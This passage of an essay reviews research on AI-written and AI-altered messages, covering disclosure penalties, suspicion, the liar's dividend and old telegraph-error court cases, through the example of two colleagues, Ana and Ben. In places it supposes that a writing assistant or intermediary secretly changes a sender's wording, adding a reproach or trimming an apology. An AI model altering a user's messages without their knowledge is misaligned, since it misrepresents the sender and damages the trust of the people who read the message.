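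Zhu and Molnar think even the readers who knew AI was a possibility were too trusting, because 46% of participants had used a chatbot for a message to someone else in the previous two weeks. But most of these people presumably wrote their other messages themselves. On average, participants reported using a chatbot for messages on 2.25 days out of 14, or 16%. Zero is therefore clearly too low a guess for the chance that a chatbot was used for an ordinary email, but 19% may be sensible.

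A second experiment seven months later, with 654 people, included text messages apologising for a cancelled dinner. *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the results were the same, and that people who often used AI for their own messages were no more suspicious than others. Molnar, in a summary for the University of Michigan, calls the harsher judgement of known AI users an "AI disclosure penalty". Readers thought these senders had made less effort and that the text reflected their feelings less accurately, and these two judgements statistically explained the whole penalty. An intruder's edit isn't evidence of how much effort Ana made, so she might escape most of this penalty if Ben learned the truth. The experiments used imaginary situations and messages written entirely by AI, so they didn't test whether someone like Ben would notice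 one strange word in a message from somebody he knows.

*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to secret alteration. The researchers took six real posts from before 2020 and had two language models rewrite them in four ways, without asking the people who wrote them. The 214 readers didn't know that AI had changed any of the posts until after they had rated them.

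The altered posts scored only 0.016 points higher than the originals on a five-point scale of trustworthiness, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. When later asked who had written each post, readers recognised 43% of the altered posts as AI-altered and 67% of the originals as human. Telling a model not to sound like AI didn't make its alterations harder to recognise.

One instruction to the models was to make a post more engaging and add an idea its author had never had. Readers rated these posts about 0.23 points more trustworthy than posts the models had only refined. Most of this gain probably didn't come from the invented idea, because posts that the models only adapted to LinkedIn gained about 0.2 points. Compared with the human originals, posts with an invented idea did significantly better on both trustworthiness and transparency only when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written them. It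 is safer to conclude only that inventing an idea didn't reduce readers' trust in the authors. But the researchers had removed the authors' names, so readers couldn't judge whether an idea sounded like someone they knew.

### Friendlier messages from a partner under suspicion

A secret change can also make people like each other more. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, DiFranzo and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments on "smart replies", short suggested answers that users could send with one tap. Smart replies are primitive by current standards, but the experiments separate the effect of the AI's words from the effect of suspecting that someone used AI.

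In the first experiment, 219 pairs of online workers discussed how their platform should handle unfairly rejected work. Both people, one of them or neither could use Google's suggested replies, which made up about 14% of the messages sent. People who used more suggested replies sent more messages per minute. Their conversations became more positive, and their partners found them more cooperative and felt closer to them.

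Afterwards, participants guessed how often their partner had used the suggestions. Their guesses had a correlation of only 0.22 with actual use and accounted for about 5% of its variation. The more often participants thought their partner had used suggestions, the less cooperative they found the partner and the less close they felt to that partner, even after the researchers adjusted for actual use.

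The evidence for the benefit comes from a stronger design than the evidence for the harm, because the researchers decided at random who saw suggestions. They used this to estimate the effect of sending suggestions, assuming that suggestions affected a conversation only when someone sent one. But reading a cheerful suggestion might also have changed what people typed. The evidence that suspicion does harm is only a correlation, and someone who found a partner cold might have decided afterwards that the partner had been sending ready-made answers.

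In a second experiment, with 299 pairs, those who saw Google's suggestions or deliberately positive ones had more positive conversations than those who saw negative suggestions or none.

An intermediary that made Ana's messages slightly warmer might therefore improve her relationship with Ben, and neither would have a reason to complain. If Ben later found out, he might wonder which of the kind remarks she had written. Hohenstein and colleagues didn't test this, because their participants were strangers who chose which suggestions to send.

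### Doubting people who wrote their own words

Suspicion can lower trust even when every word is genuine. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) uses the term "Replicant Effect" for the loss of trust that follows suspected AI use. Joos and colleagues describe the 2019 experiment behind the name, in which participants rated Airbnb host profiles written by humans. Participants trusted the profiles less when they believed that humans had written some and AI had written others, but not when they believed AI had written all of them. A mixture gives readers a reason to ask which profiles are genuine, and they tend to rely on poor clues such as wordiness or grammatical errors.

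*AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024), however, found no evidence that labelling messages as AI-assisted harmed readers' perceptions of them. Most of the participants were science and engineering students, who may have been more used to the idea of AI-assisted messages than other people. Readers may also care less about AI help with a routine text than with a thank-you letter.

Mixed settings also caused problems in the two video experiments in *Through the Looking-Glass* (Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch, 2026). In total, 2,000 people watched short clips of speakers telling a true or false story about someone they knew. Some speakers appeared as filmed, some had smoother skin and an artificial background, and others appeared as animated avatars. Each viewer saw only one of these versions in one experiment and a mixture in the other.

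AI treatment lowered viewers' trust in the speakers and their confidence in their own judgements, particularly when only some speakers used avatars. It didn't make viewers worse at detecting lies or more likely to accuse a speaker of lying. Their accuracy may have had little room to fall, because earlier research found that people detect lies with about 54% accuracy on average, hardly better than guessing.

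These viewers trusted some speakers less without believing them less often. Ben might likewise believe that Ana needs the figures but feel less comfortable relying on her. Measuring only whether he accepts her statements would miss that damage. The avatars were obvious, however, so the experiments are more about how visible AI affects trust than how a hidden edit does.

People already expect others to use such tools. Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, surveyed 477 people in Britain and 765 in the United States about AI that changes text, voices or video. The British participants each rated both open and secret use, which made the contrast obvious, and they rated open use more favorably, at 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.72 for secret use. In the American survey, each person rated only one kind,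 and the difference shrank to about 3 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. People seem to object to secrecy more when reminded that open use is possible.

In the American survey, participants rated others' likelihood of using the tools at 71 out of 100 and their own at 40. Their views of what was acceptable matched their expectations for themselves much more closely than their expectations for others. Purcell and colleagues conclude that people overestimate others' use, but they didn't measure actual use, so participants may instead have understated their own.

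Zhu and Molnar reached the opposite conclusion. Their participants guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot for messages, but 46% of the participants had done so themselves in the past two weeks. People who take online surveys may use chatbots more than the general public, though. A national survey that Zhu and Molnar cite found that about 39% of working-age Americans used generative AI for any purpose, which would make the guess slightly too high. Neither study settles whether people guess too high or too low. Participants guessed a lower figure, 34%, for their friends, relatives and close colleagues, so Ben would probably suspect a stranger before he suspected Ana.

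### When a false denial works

Widespread doubt gives people a new excuse: they can call real evidence fake. Researchers call the benefit of doing this the "liar's dividend." Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested it in *The Liar's Dividend*, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 participants. They proposed that a politician caught in a scandal could gain in two ways, by making the facts seem uncertain or by rallying supporters against an opponent.

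Williamson, in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, reports that politicians kept more support by falsely calling a story about their wrongdoing fake than by apologising or staying silent. The tactic worked with voters of different parties, but less well when there was video of the wrongdoing. In another of the researchers' experiments, fact-checking could remove the benefit.

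Video may not remain such good protection. In an experiment by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), false claims that a recording was a deepfake discredited genuine audiovisual material. Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, also report that realistic AI videos disrupt people's confidence in authentic ones. These findings don't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because false claims can discredit video even if they are less effective against it.

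### "I never wrote that"

None of these experiments tested a private message, so we can only infer whether the liar's dividend applies to Ana and Ben. Ana would struggle to benefit by rallying supporters, because Ben doesn't belong to a party that wants her to be innocent. She could more easily benefit from uncertainty, because text is easier to alter convincingly than video and she can deny one word while admitting the rest. Saying "I did ask for the figures, but I never wrote 'finally'" sounds more plausible than denying the whole message.

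On the other hand, Ben knows Ana and can ask to see her copy, which voters usually can't do with a politician. Ben may also want to believe her because they have to keep working together.

Ben can learn little from Ana's denial alone. Suppose Ana would always deny a reproach that an intermediary had added, but would falsely deny her own one time in 20. Her denial is then 20 times as likely if someone altered the message as if she wrote the reproach herself. If Ben initially puts the chance of alteration at 1 in 10,000, her denial raises it to only about 0.2%, and even if she is honest, she will look like someone who regrets her tone. If well-publicised attacks have led him to start at 1 in 100, her denial raises it to about 17%, which helps her equally whether she is honest or lying.

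More evidence can help Ben tell whether Ana wrote "finally" or an AI system added it. If she didn't write it, she can immediately offer to open her sent folder in front of him, but if she did, she has a reason not to. Ben shouldn't treat reluctance as proof, because she may not want him to see her other mail. And if her own writing assistant added the word before the message was sent, the copy in her sent folder could make it look as though she wrote it.

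She might not deny it, because people often accept altered words as their own. If she apologizes to Ben for "finally", she will have confessed to a reproach she never made.

### Apologies

An apology is especially easy to devalue because its point is to show what the sender feels. Zhu and Molnar cite a study by Ella Glikson and Omri Asscher in which readers found an apology written with AI less sincere and were less willing to forgive. The effect was weaker if the AI had only translated the apology or corrected its grammar, so people seem to distinguish help with the wording from help with the feeling.

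*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) compared apologies with messages that blamed someone. Readers thought these messages revealed less about the sender's moral character when they carried an AI label. If Ana tells Ben that her assistant wrote the reproach, he may hold it against her less, but he also has a reason to discount her apology if she uses the same assistant to write it.

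An intermediary could also damage a real apology from Ana to Ben by cutting "I was wrong" or adding an excuse. Ben would probably find the result half-hearted, and Ana would think he had rejected a full apology. If they already suspect that their mail is being altered, she would do better to apologise in person, where he can hear all of it and she can see how he reacts.

### Contracts and evidence

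Courts ruled on altered messages long before email. In *Henkel v Pape* (1870), an English buyer ordered three rifles by telegram, but the telegraph clerk sent "the" instead of "three". The seller delivered 50, the number they had discussed earlier, and the court made the buyer pay for only three. In *Ayer v. Western Union* (1887), a telegraph company dropped the word "ten" from a seller's price of "two ten". Maine's highest court held the seller to the lower price because he had chosen to use the telegraph, though he could recover his loss from the company.

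These cases involved mistakes, not secret tampering, and they support opposite conclusions. The American reasoning would fit better if Ana's assistant made an error than if an intruder edited the message, because she had chosen the assistant. Either way, one of two honest people may have to bear a loss or try to recover it from somebody else.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that most US states have adopted, deals with changed messages more directly. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting changes and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of a change the other would have caught by following it. An agreement to confirm every price by phone could therefore protect Ana legally as well as help her catch changes.

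Ordinary evidence rules are less helpful. In US federal courts, someone who offers an email as evidence generally needs only enough proof for a jury to find that it is what they claim. Lawyers can point to the sender's address, details that few other people knew, and replies that fit the conversation. A message with one altered word still has all of these, because the sender wrote the rest.

Ana's intact copy would help her, but Ben's lawyer could suggest that she had edited it, and her lawyer could suggest the same about Ben's copy. If Ana had copied Carla on the message, Carla's copy might settle the matter, unless the same intermediary had delivered it too.
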